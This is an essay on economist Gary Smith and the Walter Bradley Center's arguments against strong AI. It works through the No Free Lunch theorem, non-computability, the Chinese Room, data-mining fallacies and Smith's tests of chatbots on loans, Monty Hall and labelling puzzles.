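# Gary Smith and the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence

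## The founding of the center and its case against strong AI

Gary Smith is an economist at Pomona College in California who criticizes the claims that companies and researchers make for artificial intelligence (AI). He is also a senior fellow of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which has published his arguments on its podcast and website, both called Mind Matters. Smith argues mostly from statistics and the mistakes that AI systems make, while the center starts from a view of what human beings are.

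The center is a program of the Discovery Institute, a conservative think tank in Seattle that Bruce Chapman and George Gilder founded in 1990. The institute is best known for promoting intelligent design, the claim that a designing intelligence best explains certain features of living things. The scientific community rejects that claim, and much of the criticism of the center starts from this connection. The center argues against strong AI. In philosophy, the term means the view that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. People at the center also use it for the prediction that machines will match and then surpass human intelligence. A machine might conceivably outdo people at every intellectual task and still experience nothing, so an argument that machines can't have minds doesn't automatically show that they can't be very capable.

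### From Baylor to Seattle

The center grew out of a friendship at Baylor University, a Baptist institution in Waco, Texas. Robert J. Marks, an electrical engineer who works on neural networks, met Walter Bradley while teaching at the University of Washington. Bradley, then a professor at Texas A&M, was touring universities to encourage Christian academics to live their faith openly, as Marks recalled in AI and Faith's *Talking with Robert Marks*. Bradley, an engineer and materials scientist who died in 2025, had co-written *The Mystery of Life's Origin* (1984), an early text of the intelligent design movement. Both men later moved to Baylor, where Marks became close to William Dembski, a mathematician, philosopher and leading proponent of intelligent design. Marks and Dembski were soon publishing together.

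Dembski already had a difficult history at Baylor. According to *Web site sparks new intelligent design battle at BU* (Woods, 2007), he directed the university's Michael Polanyi Center, the first center for the study of intelligent design on a research university's campus, from 1999 to 2000. A second conflict came in 2007, over pages that Marks had put on a Baylor server for his "Evolutionary Informatics Lab", including papers written with Dembski. On July 20 the Discovery Institute posted a podcast interview with Marks. A week later the dean of engineering, Benjamin Kelley, cited anonymous complaints and asked Marks to remove the site, according to the student newspaper article *New intelligent design conflict hits BU* (St. Amant, 2007). Baylor took the site offline in early August.

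The two sides never agreed on why. Baylor's spokesman told Woods that the content was irrelevant and that the university objected only to independent work that looked like Baylor's own. Marks's lawyer replied that Marks had accepted a disclaimer at a meeting on August 9 and that Baylor had then gone back on the deal. Baylor's general counsel denied that there had been a final deal. *Robert Marks*, a critical account of the affair, adds that Baylor was willing to keep hosting the site with a disclaimer and without the word "laboratory". However, Dembski quoted Kelley's original message in a reader's comment under Woods's article. The complaints in that quotation are about an interview and a website on "evolutionary computing associated ID", with no mention of branding. If Dembski quoted the message accurately, the subject of the site started the affair, whatever grounds the university gave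 later.

Marks told AI and Faith that the fight made the three men "a band of brothers in conflict". When Dembski later went into business, he and Marks decided to start a center and name it after Bradley. Dembski paid the start-up costs, and John West, a vice president of the Discovery Institute, helped organize it. The institute's advance notice, Mind Matters' *The Threat, Promise, and Limits of AI*, promised to cover job losses, addictive products and privacy, but it opened with the question of whether people are "meat-clad robots" produced by unguided evolution. The center was thus linked with intelligent design from the start, because in both debates the institute's side holds that intelligence cannot be reduced to matter in motion.

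The center opened in Seattle on July 11, 2018, with Marks as director. According to *About the Center*, its mission is to explore the benefits and challenges of AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", the view that humans differ in kind from animals and machines. A research program with that mission can investigate how people differ from machines, but it can hardly conclude that they don't. Marks, however, has presented human exceptionalism as a conclusion, saying it is "a given" because AI will never duplicate certain human attributes. His reasoning therefore depends entirely on the arguments that AI will never do so.

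The center also has aims that do not depend on its case against strong AI. It wants to teach people skills that will keep them employable, promote healthy habits with technology, and support small businesses in poor countries. Its most visible product is Mind Matters. Marks hosts the podcast and the science journalist Denyse O'Leary edits the articles, according to Mind Matters' *About*, though others have also hosted episodes.

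### The master algorithm

Dembski could not attend the launch, so Marks read his speech aloud. The published text, *How Humans Can Thrive in a World of Increasing Automation*, begins with AI's achievements: programs that play chess, Go and Jeopardy, Google's search business, Facebook's filtering, and self-driving cars, which seemed close. In every case, he argued, engineers had fitted a particular algorithm (a step-by-step procedure) to a narrow, well-defined problem. More programmers and faster computers would enlarge this library of programs, he said, but something would still have to pick the right program for the situation and adapt it.

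Dembski called the missing piece a "master algorithm". He said that human-level AI would need one and that AI researchers had made "zero headway" toward it. So far, his argument rested on a lack of evidence, and a believer in strong AI can reply that the work takes time.

Dembski's next argument, if it succeeded, would rule out that reply. He cited the No Free Lunch theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, along with his own work with Marks on "Conservation of Information". He argued that these results imply every problem-solving algorithm must be adapted to specific problems, so a master algorithm, which would have to be perfectly general, cannot exist. People, he said, do match their abilities to whatever problems come up. He concluded that human intelligence differs in kind from machine intelligence, and credited the idea to Descartes, who had called reason a universal instrument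 and said that machines need a special adaptation for each action.

Dembski wavers somewhat in the speech. In a passage apparently about human-level machines, he said he was not calling them impossible, only noting the lack of progress. That is a much weaker claim than a mathematical proof would support, and it may be more defensible.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

The theorem is sound. It concerns a searcher who looks for a good item in a finite collection, learns an item's value only by inspecting it, and never inspects the same item twice. Averaged over all possible problems, every search method does equally well. "All possible problems" means every way of assigning values to the items, with each assignment counting the same. In symbols, let $f$ be an assignment of values, and let $P(d \mid f, m, a)$ be the probability that method $a$ turns up the sequence of values $d$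 in its first $m$ inspections. Then for any two methods $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2).$$

A small example shows why. Three boxes each hide a "yes" or a "no", and a searcher tries to find a "yes" by opening as few boxes as possible. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible problems. The table compares searching from left to right with searching from right to left.

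| Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Looks needed, left to right | Looks needed, right to left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | 2 |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | no | 1 | 3 |
| no | yes | yes | 2 | 1 |
| no | yes | no | 2 | 2 |
| no | no | yes | 3 | 1 |
| no | no | no | never | never |

Any box a searcher opens first holds a "yes" in four of the eight problems. Each searcher succeeds on the first look in four problems, on the second in two and on the third in one, and fails in one. Using the first box's contents to choose the second doesn't help either, because whatever the first box held, each of the other two holds a "yes" in half of the remaining problems.

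Suppose the world only produces problems in which no "no" comes after a "yes". Four of the eight rows remain: no-no-no, no-no-yes, no-yes-yes and yes-yes-yes. Opening box 3 first now succeeds immediately in three of the four cases, while opening box 1 first does so in one. The theorem still holds for the full set of eight, but it can no longer be used to choose a method.

This is the main reply to Dembski, and it seems decisive against the argument as he gave it. Real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible ones, because objects persist, causes resemble one another and sentences follow grammar, while almost all possible problems are noise. Of all the ways to assign a thousand yes/no values, fewer than one in a thousand have enough pattern for a program to describe them with a saving of more than ten bits over listing the values, and no one needs a machine that does well on the rest.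 Dembski's argument works only if "general" means "better than chance across every logically possible problem", whereas human-level AI only has to be general across the sorts of problems that people face. A system adapted to the world's regularities could be that general without violating any theorem.

Conservation of Information does not close the gap. The idea is roughly that a search can beat blind chance only by drawing on information about the problem that came from somewhere. This is true in the example, since opening box 3 first helps only someone who knows about the ordering. But a machine can get such information from data, for example through training.

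A second difficulty is that the theorem applies to any searcher, whatever it is made of. A person facing the three boxes, with all eight problems equally likely, also finds a "yes" on the first look half of the time, and could do better only by knowing what was in a box without opening it. If the theorem showed that no machine can be a general problem-solver, it would show the same about people. Dembski might answer that human minds are not algorithms, so results about algorithms don't apply to them, but that is the conclusion he was trying to reach, and it would need a separate argument.

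### "Zero headway" after eight years

The claim about evidence could still be right even though the theorem does not support it, so it needs to be checked separately. In 2018 it was an understandable exaggeration, because the best-known systems mostly did one thing each. Large language models have since changed the evidence. They learn to predict text, and companies usually train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. A single model then handles law, chemistry and computer code.

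*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced one measure of that breadth, an exam of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nearly a thousand specialists contributed. One sample question is about the tendons attached to a small bone in hummingbirds, and another is about the closed syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew. The best score on the full set in that paper was 8%. Scores were low partly because the exam's makers kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed, but they thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

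The range of work a single model now does is better evidence. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and, for approved users, Claude Mythos 5.2, which uses the same underlying model. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that, before release, the model helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, designed three working electronic devices, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. Bringing the right abilities to such different problems is at least a modest version of the job Dembski assigned to the master algorithm.

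Robotics offers a more direct test of the "library" picture. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report that the model controls robots better than its predecessors, even on tasks it was not explicitly trained for. On a public benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat most of the AI systems built specifically to control robots. If every AI success were a narrow solution to a narrow problem, the specialized systems should have won.

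None of this means that the model matches people at everything. *Humanity's Last Exam* cautions that a high score would not by itself indicate artificial general intelligence, because the exam covers closed questions with checkable answers and leaves out open-ended research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when six models tried actual work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met the standard the group expects of its employees. Dembski could therefore still maintain that no machine has the full human range, but the claim of "zero headway" is no longer tenable.

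### Marks and the non-computable human

Marks's case does not rely on the master algorithm. Marks (2022), in *Non-Computable You*, starts from the premise that computers can only execute algorithms. Anything non-algorithmic is therefore non-computable, and no computer will ever do it, however fast it gets. People, he argues, do non-algorithmic things every day. (Smith contributed a line of advance praise to the book, calling it "fascinating and entertaining", which is not quite an endorsement of the thesis.)

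The first half of this rests on real mathematics. Some well-defined tasks have no algorithm. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could always decide correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's code and does the opposite of what H predicts, looping forever if H predicts a stop and stopping if H predicts a loop. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. Alan Turing proved this in 1936, and the result holds however much hardware improves.

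The second half is problematic. Marks's main example is biting into a lemon. Nobody can convey the sour taste to a man born without taste or smell, however complete the description. Marks infers that nobody could write software that duplicates the experience. He calls such experiences "qualia", a term from philosophy, and gives the pain of having a broken wrist set as another example. He extends the point to love, understanding, creativity and consciousness, which he thinks a machine can mimic but never have. He says anyone who expects future programs to close the gap is appealing to a "Software of the Gaps".

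But the lemon example is about the limits of description. The man in the story lacks working senses, and words can't replace them. This doesn't show that no physical or computational process could produce the taste. Some process in the speaker's own body evidently does, even though the speaker can't put the taste into words either. Whether that process is a computation is the question in dispute. The halting problem is also a poor model for the taste of lemon. It requires a definite answer to each of infinitely many questions, which is why a proof can show that no algorithm supplies them all. A taste is not a list of answers, so it is unclear what proving it "non-computable" would involve.

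In *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, presses this point. He wrote the piece as one side of a planned debate book, with Selmer Bringsjord, who also praised Marks's book, on the other. Rapaport argues that because computability is a mathematical notion, only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of thinking is not computable. Many people have offered such arguments, but none has won the general acceptance that Turing's proof has. He concludes only that there is no known logical reason why machines won't match human intelligence, not that they will, and he treats consciousness and qualia as possible stumbling blocks.

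Rapaport also questions the line between mimicking and doing. A computer that composes in the style of Bach is writing music, good or bad, not pretending to. That reply works much better for creativity than for pain, since a machine could grimace convincingly without being in pain. The distinction matters because Marks uses the argument to predict that AI will never replace attorneys, physicians or design engineers. His prediction depends on a limit to what machines can do, and even if he is right that they feel nothing, that would not establish one. Anthropic reports that its latest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. If this took no understanding in Marks's sense, then the work does not require such understanding.

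Marks has not changed his position in response to these developments. In a letter of January 11, 2026, offering lectures to a society of engineers, Marks (2026) called large language models "incredible" and expected them to change "the way we do everything". He also wrote that AI "will never possess emotions, creativity, or understanding", as he had argued in his 2022 book. He compared this limit to the impossibility of trisecting an angle with compass and straightedge and of building a perpetual motion machine. Mathematicians have proved the first impossible, and the second would violate some of the best-tested laws in physics, but Marks's claim about AI so far has no comparable proof or physical law to support it.

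The physicist Roger Penrose, whom Marks names in the letter as a great influence, made the argument that comes closest to a proof. It starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, and so is not following those rules. The usual objection is that the mathematician sees this only by assuming that the rules are consistent, and a machine working by the same rules can also prove that if they are consistent, the statement is true. To know more than the machine, people would need a reliable way of knowing that the rules are consistent, and no one has shown that they have one that works in general.

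The center's own circle is divided on whether human thought is computational. Winston Ewert, who has written a book with Marks and Dembski, accepts that it is, according to Mind Matters' *AGI, the Halting Problem and the Human Mind*. He still reaches the center's conclusion, arguing from the halting problem that an algorithm can create only algorithms less sophisticated than itself, so AI can never surpass its makers. Ewert concedes that this reading of the theorem is new, and it goes well beyond what Turing proved. Turing's result limits what a program can decide about all other programs, but it doesn't limit how complex a program's output can be. A very short program that prints every possible program in turn will eventually print some far more complex than itself.

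## Smith's first podcasts on data mining and machine understanding

Smith came to the center as a podcast guest in the summer of 2019, when Marks interviewed him about *The AI Delusion*, which Oxford University Press had published in 2018. Smith had by then spent years working on the misuse of statistics, mostly in finance and sport. He is now an emeritus professor with a long record of "debunking dubious uses of data", according to his Pomona College faculty page, *Gary N. Smith*.

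Mind Matters released the interviews as four short episodes in 2019. The first came out in June, followed by *The Texas Sharpshooter Fallacies* on June 20, *Time Passes, Love Fades, But What Does "It" All Mean?* on August 1, and *The Holy Grail of Artificial Intelligence* on August 8. Mind Matters also released *Bingecast*, a compilation of nearly an hour, on December 26.

It is harder to establish when Smith became a senior fellow. No announcement has turned up. The write-up of the first interview, Mind Matters' *AI Delusions* (2019), gives only his post at Pomona, as do the notes to the December compilation. Neither Mind Matters' *Walter Bradley Center* (2020), a review of the center's year, nor the review for 2021 mentions him. The earliest dated text with the title appears to be a podcast transcript from January 2025, Mind Matters' *The Hype and Limitations of Generative AI* (2025), in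 which Marks introduces him as "a senior fellow of the Bradley Center". He probably had the title well before that, because an undated Mind Matters article uses it and discusses an early version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Mind Matters' *Computers' Stupidity Makes Them Dangerous* (2019), which Smith wrote that August, now gives the title in its author box, but the box also lists a book from 2024, so it doesn't show that he had the title in 2019.

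### Patterns without a theory

In the first episode, Smith told Marks that computers are very good at finding correlations but "absolutely useless at deciding whether they make sense". One of his examples was the Super Bowl indicator, a sportswriter's joke from 1978 that predicts the stock market's direction from which of American football's two conferences the champion comes from. The indicator had at one point been right more than 90% of the time, and Smith had friends on Wall Street who rooted for the Rams because of it. From 2007 to 2017 it did no better than a coin flip.

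Smith uses "data mining" to mean searching data for patterns like this without a theory of which ones to expect. Mind Matters' *Can AI Combat Misleading Medical Research?* (2019) recounts how he used two versions of the "Texas sharpshooter fallacy" to explain the problem with it. In one, a poor marksman paints a thousand targets on a barn, hits one by luck and then erases the others. A researcher does the same by testing many theories and reporting only the one that worked. In the other, the shooter fires at a blank wall and paints a target around the hole, like a researcher who stumbles on a pattern and pretends to have been looking for it.

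The arithmetic is simple. Researchers commonly test at the 5% level, which means that they count a pattern as a find if chance alone would produce one at least that strong no more than 5% of the time. Suppose someone tests 1,000 predictors that have nothing to do with the outcome. The expected number of false finds is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.05 = 50.$$

Far fewer tests are enough to cause trouble. With 20 useless predictors that are independent of one another, the chance of at least one false find is

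$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

In his August 2019 article, Smith made up 1,000 people, half of whom had suffered heart attacks, and assigned them random spending in 100 categories. A test at the 5% significance level would flag about five of those categories on average. Smith reported that the people without heart attacks had "spent" more on small appliances and household paper products. A person would laugh at this, he wrote, but a computer would take it seriously because it doesn't understand what a heart attack or a small appliance is. If the program is a black box, people can't see which patterns it relies on, so they can't spot the meaningless ones.

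Academic careers make the problem worse because researchers have to publish, and journals and newspapers prefer striking results to inconclusive ones. Someone who tries 20 ideas and writes up the one that worked may not feel dishonest, but readers who never hear about the other 19 can't judge the result. Smith and Marks also discussed Diederik Stapel, a psychologist who fabricated data. Fabrication is a different problem from searching data for patterns, which can mislead even honest researchers. Mind Matters concluded that more and better AI was not the answer, because the pressure comes from people. However, software can at least record every test, which allows a statistician to set a stricter threshold.

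The usual remedy is to test the finds again on fresh data. About 5% of the 50 false finds, or 2.5, pass a second test by chance. If the pattern also has to point in the same direction as before, only about 1.25 pass. Most real effects pass again. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 predictors matter and that each test detects a real effect 80% of the time. The first test then gives about 8 real finds and 50 false ones, so only about 14% of the finds are real. After the second test, about 6.4 real finds and 2.5 false ones remain, so about 72% are real.

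New data also showed that the patterns in some of Smith's own examples were unreliable. The Super Bowl indicator failed in later seasons. Smith's article describes a company that tried different web page colors in nearly 100 countries and concluded that British customers preferred teal. It changed the British page to teal, and sales fell. In both cases, a theory would have revealed the problem sooner than the new data did.

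Smith generally holds that a pattern still needs a theory. Mind Matters reports that he regards putting data before theory as the most dangerous mistake in working with data. One reason is that a search through a million useless predictors leaves about 2,500 false positives even after a second test. An analyst who keeps testing new ideas on the same "fresh" data is also soon mining that data.

A better argument comes from a medical study that Smith discussed with Marks. Its researchers had looked at tobacco and other habits before they found a link between coffee and pancreatic cancer, which they published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Smith said they had tested too many things and had also compared the cancer patients with other patients of the same doctors. Many of those other patients had ulcers and had given up coffee, so the cancer patients drank more coffee than the comparison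 group, though coffee had not made them ill. A second study with patients from the same kind of practice would probably have found the same link. Repeating a test protects against coincidence but does little against a bias that is present both times, and spotting this one requires some knowledge of ulcers and coffee.

Smith is right that testing on fresh data is not enough, though he may expect too much of theory. Doctors used aspirin successfully for some seventy years before anyone explained how it worked. Seeming absurd is also not a reliable reason to reject a finding. Smith's own research found that stocks with clever ticker symbols, such as WOOF, beat the market, a result that *The Economist* called "too farfetched for a sitcom". A theory is most valuable where the data are biased or conditions are likely to change, because it gives some idea of when a pattern will stop holding.

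Smith's claim that bigger data sets produce more nonsense is true when "bigger" means more variables. With more observations of the same variables, the share of false finds stays the same, but the false correlations are weaker. A correlation has to reach about 0.2 to pass a 5% test with 100 observations, but only about 0.02 with 10,000, and few people would act on one that weak.

### Watson and Ada

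Smith's main example of an overrated machine was Watson, IBM's question-answering system, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011. Smith told Marks that the contest was unfair in two ways, according to Mind Matters' *Why an AI pioneer thinks Watson is a "fraud"* (2019). The human players had to wait for a light before they pressed the buzzer, while Watson received an electronic signal and reacted faster. IBM's team also didn't want ambiguous clues, such as puns and riddles, because Watson couldn't look up the answers.

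The complaint about the buzzer is fair, although speed only helps a player who has a correct answer ready. The complaint about the clues, which Mind Matters' *IBM's Watson Is NOT Our New Computer Overlord* describes as specially chosen "softball" questions, is weaker. A third party picked the clues at random from shows that *Jeopardy*'s writers had prepared but never broadcast. This protected Watson from trick questions aimed at its weaknesses, but it did not mean that Watson got easy ones.

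Watson made one famous mistake, guessing Toronto when a clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The answer was Chicago. Smith thought Watson had apparently lost track of what "its" referred to in the second part of the clue. He also mentioned an advertisement in which Watson told Bob Dylan that his songs were about how "time passes" and "love fades". Smith's friend Roger Schank, a pioneer of AI research, replied that Dylan was a protest singer, and that a program counting words would miss this because Dylan didn't use words like "anti-war". Schank called Watson a fraud, but he aimed the charge mainly at IBM's advertising and allowed that Watson's ability to "crunch words" might have some value.

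Smith and Marks expected Watson to do badly in medicine, and it did. In Mind Matters' *Does New A.I. Live Up to the Hype?* (2023), Smith and the technology writer Jeffrey Funk reported that IBM had sold it "for parts" after ten years and $15 billion. It is less certain that Watson failed because it didn't understand words. Medical records are messy, and hospitals have other reasons to reject an expensive product.

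Ada is a weaker example. Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign used the program to help decide where to spend money and send her, and Smith treated her defeat as a warning against trusting computers over people. According to the show notes for the third episode, the lesson is that the things that count often can't be measured. That may be true, but one narrow defeat can't show that the campaign would have done better without Ada. Clinton lost Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by less than one percentage point each, and polls had misled human strategists about those states too.

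Smith's most testable claim in these episodes was that computers got only about 50% of a kind of puzzle named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd right, no better than guessing. In Smith's example, someone can't cut down a tree with an axe "because it is too small", and a reader has to work out whether "it" means the tree or the axe. People know at once because they know what axes do. Smith said computers did badly because they don't know what any of the words mean.

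That figure was out of date before the end of 2019. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI reported a model that answered 90% of the standard set correctly. They suspected that statistical patterns in the questions gave away the answers, so they wrote a harder set, on which the best model scored 79% and people 94%. Smith could fairly have said that the 90% overstated the model's understanding. But current language models routinely handle sentences like the one about the axe, and they can explain why paper towels are unlikely to prevent heart attacks, the kind of judgment Smith had thought computers useless at.

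### The Chinese Room

In the fourth episode, Smith and Marks moved from Watson's mistakes to whether it understood anything at all. They called Watson a real-world instance of the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules, then copies out the characters they prescribe and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are dealing with a native speaker, yet the man doesn't understand any of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program also just follows rules for handling symbols, so running a program can't by itself be enough for understanding.

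Smith gave the example of Nigel Richards, who has twice won the French-language Scrabble championship after memorizing the dictionary, without knowing what the words mean. Smith said computers treat words the same way.

The best-known objection is the systems reply. Its defenders accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but argue that he is only one part of a system that might understand it, along with the rulebook and any notes he keeps. A Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single neuron in their brain does. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and work entirely in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word. Defenders of the reply say this begs the question. A man who had absorbed so many rules might have a second system running in his head that understood Chinese, and asking him in English whether he understood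 would test only the first, English-speaking one.

The disagreement is over whether a part's lack of understanding is evidence about the whole, and no experiment has settled the question. Searle's argument shows that fluent answers don't prove understanding, but it doesn't show that understanding is absent whenever a program produces them.

Watson is an odd choice for the argument. The room in Searle's story never makes a mistake that reveals its lack of understanding, but Watson put Toronto in the United States. Smith's favorite test question, whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with your eyes closed, is meant to draw a bad answer from a machine. Richards would fail just as quickly if someone spoke to him in French. Such failures are evidence about performance, and better systems can remove them. Searle's argument would apply equally to a machine that never failed, so it can't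 be used to predict that machines will fail.

Marks still made such a prediction, based on his argument that computers can only ever do what an algorithm can do. Smith was more cautious. He called common sense the holy grail of AI, and Mind Matters presented him as wondering whether machines would ever achieve it.

### Where Smith sees the danger

Before he met Marks on the podcast, Smith set out his view of AI risk in a talk at Claremont McKenna College on September 18, 2018. He argued that the real danger is that people *think* computers are smarter than they are and therefore trust them with important decisions. The announcement, Claremont McKenna College's *The AI Delusion* (2018), contrasted this with many people's fear that superintelligent machines will enslave or eliminate humans to protect themselves. Smith repeated the argument almost word for word in his August 2019 article, with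 examples including loan and job applications, medical diagnoses and stock trades.

The warning about trust is sound however good the machines are. Users soon lose confidence in a system that is wrong half the time, but they may keep trusting one that is wrong once in a hundred times, and then they won't check the answer that is wrong.

Smith's reasons for dismissing the other danger have held up less well. In the article he paraphrased Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who had asked how machines could take over the world when they can't work out what "it" refers to in a simple sentence. Machines can now do this, so Etzioni's question is no longer a reason to doubt a takeover. The Chinese Room isn't a reason either, since a machine could do great harm without understanding anything in Searle's sense. The two dangers are also less separate than Smith made them sound, because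 if a capable system did have harmful aims, people who trusted it too much would be the ones to give it the power to act on those aims.

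## Smith on chatbots, AGI and the AI bubble, 2022 to 2026

In January 2022, Smith tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, with his question about walking downstairs backwards with closed eyes. The output was "That depends. Do you have a TV?", he recalled in *No, Large Reasoning Models Do Not Reason* (Mind Matters, 2025). Chatbots became his main subject after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Of twenty articles by Smith that Mind Matters lists from mid-2025 to June 2026, seventeen are at least partly about AI. Around May 2026, he launched a newsletter on Substack.

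An early response to ChatGPT, Mind Matters' *Let’s Take the “I” Out of AI*, shows his method. Smith gave ChatGPT the Monty Hall problem, in which a prize is behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, the host opens a losing door among the others, and the player may then switch. Switching wins two times out of three, and ChatGPT got this right. Smith then raised the number of doors to ten. ChatGPT now advised against switching, on the grounds that it would win with probability 1/8, which it called lower than 1/10. If the host opens one door and the player moves to one of the eight others, the true chance is

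$$\frac{9}{10} \times \frac{1}{8} = \frac{9}{80} \approx 11\%,$$

slightly better than the 10% for staying. Smith asked twice more and got two other wrong answers.

He concluded that debating whether machines are "intelligent" is a distraction, and that people should ask whether a machine is competent enough to be trusted with a specific task. This is a good standard, and evidence can settle whether a machine meets it, which is not true of much of the center's case.

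Marks interviewed Smith about all this in late 2024. Mind Matters released the first part, *The AI Bubble* (2025), on January 9, 2025, and the second a week later. In June 2026, the center reissued both parts as a single Mind Matters episode, *Mind Over Models* (2026). The next day, a sister podcast, Intelligent Design the Future, rebroadcast them as *The Evaporating Promise of AGI* (2026). In the interviews, Smith calls OpenAI's o1 the "latest and greatest" version of ChatGPT, but o1 was eighteen months old by the time of the reissue.

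### Data mining with words

In *The Core Problem with Large Language Models* (Mind Matters, 2026), Smith connected chatbots to his older work on data mining. He argued that LLMs also mine data, but for patterns in words instead of numbers, and that they can't distinguish true statements from false ones because they don't relate the words to the world. One of his examples of ordinary data mining was a strategy for trading stocks based on how often people searched Google for the word "debt". Over the seven years that its inventors studied, it returned 23.0% a year, against 2.2% for holding the stocks. Over the next seven years it returned 2.81%, against 8.60%.

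On the podcast he also described a larger study, done with a student, of ten investment funds run entirely by AI. All ten did worse than the S&P 500 stock index, by an average of about 8% a year. Of 44 funds in which people could overrule the AI, 34 did worse than the index. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because most funds run by people also trail the index over long periods. Traders compete away any pattern that is easy to find, so even people who understand what they are buying struggle to beat the market.

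The comparison with chatbots is only partly right. The debt strategy failed because it had fitted coincidences in old data. A language model that had learned mostly coincidences would fail on new text too, but these models are good at handling sentences that nobody has written before. The coffee study that Smith discussed in 2019 is a closer parallel because it had a built-in bias. If people often write something false, a model can learn it from them, and more writing of the same kind won't help.

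Smith thought he had found a case of this with bears. In 2023 ChatGPT told him that Russia had sent about 49 bears into space, and invented a *National Geographic* article to support it. Russia has sent none. In 2024 he tried Microsoft's Copilot, which also said 49, named some of the bears and gave four references. Smith told Mind Matters that three of them were about ChatGPT's mistake and two were his own articles. He blamed training on a polluted internet. However, Copilot could search the web, and its sentence about the 49 bears, which Smith read out, is word for word the one he had printed in 2023. Copilot probably found his article and repeated the mistake he was quoting. That is an embarrassing error, but it doesn't show that bad training data had damaged the model. OpenAI's o1, which Smith tried the day before the recording, mentioned "a few bears" and gave no sources.

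### The tenth physics textbook

Smith's best-known argument against artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a computer that can do any reasoning a human can do, is that training models on more text brings diminishing returns. He and Jeffrey Funk made it in *The Promise of Artificial General Intelligence is Evaporating* (Mind Matters, 2024), and Smith repeated it to Marks. He compared a model to a student who has learned the material in one physics textbook and gets little from a second and almost nothing from a tenth. More text won't make a model understand, he said, just as memorizing the formulas again won't make the student understand physics. He and Funk also cited reports that OpenAI's next model, Orion, was improving less than its predecessors had.

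The analogy works for facts, but besides reading, students learn physics by working through problems and finding out which of their answers were wrong. AI companies had begun training models in much the same way, on mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer can check. Diminishing returns from text therefore don't imply diminishing returns from training as a whole.

The article's main test was a question about a car loan. Is it better to borrow $47,000 for one year at 9% interest or for ten years at 1%? In January 2024 three chatbots chose the one-year loan because the total payments were smaller, and a preview of o1 later did the same. With monthly payments, the totals are about $49,323 for one year and $49,409 for ten. The chatbots were right about the totals, but the borrower of the ten-year loan keeps most of the money for years and can earn interest on it. The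 proper comparison is between present values,

$$PV = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\text{payment}}{(1+r)^t},$$

where $r$ is the monthly return the borrower could get elsewhere and $n$ is the number of payments. At 5% a year, the payments on the one-year loan are worth about $48,000 today and those on the ten-year loan about $38,800. The advice would have cost Smith some $9,200, and the ten-year loan wins for anyone who can earn even 0.1% a year. This is probably his best example, because the question is realistic, the answer is clear and several models made the same mistake.

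### Girls, pigs and possums

His river-crossing example is harder to assess. In the classic puzzle, a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river one at a time, without leaving the goat alone with either of the others. Smith said he had asked o1 a version with just a man, a goat and a boat, where the man and goat can simply cross together. But the answer he read out was about a girl who took a pig back and forth several times, and at the end the pig took the boat across by itself.

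Neither Smith nor Marks mentioned the change of characters, and Mind Matters' written summary, *Why Generative AI Will Not End Up Running the World* (2025), presents the answer as a reply to the question about the man and the goat. Smith may have read from a different version of his test. That version was presumably just as easy, so o1 still seems to have failed, but nobody can check the exchange as broadcast.

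Marks said that ChatGPT used to complete "John's mother has three children, Snap, Crackle and..." with "Pop", after the cereal mascots, when the answer is John. It now got this right, and Marks supposed that someone at OpenAI had put a "Band-Aid" on the mistake. Smith repeated the word and said that people correcting a model's mistakes doesn't make the model intelligent.

Companies do employ people to correct their models. But a better answer could also come from a better model, and a single question can't distinguish between the two explanations. Smith found this himself in a test he describes in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Inherently Frail and Unreliable* (Mind Matters, 2026). He had earlier asked GPT-5 for a picture of a possum with five body parts labeled, and four of the labels were wrong. When he gave Google's Gemini 3 the same request on two days, the labels were right both times.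 He suspected that Google's trainers had seen his article, so he tried variations: a possum with six labels, a kangaroo, a rabbit, then the six-label possum again. Gemini got all four wrong, which convinced him that he was right. But when he returned to the original request, Gemini got it wrong twice.

To his credit, Smith changed his mind about what the tests showed, and he noted that random variation in the answers makes models hard to test. The arithmetic supports him. If the wording made no difference and Gemini happened to get two of the first six attempts right, both successes would fall on the original wording in only 1 of 15 possible arrangements, or about 7%, which looks suspicious. Including the last two attempts, both failures, raises the figure to 6 of 28, or about 21%, which is weak evidence that the wording mattered.

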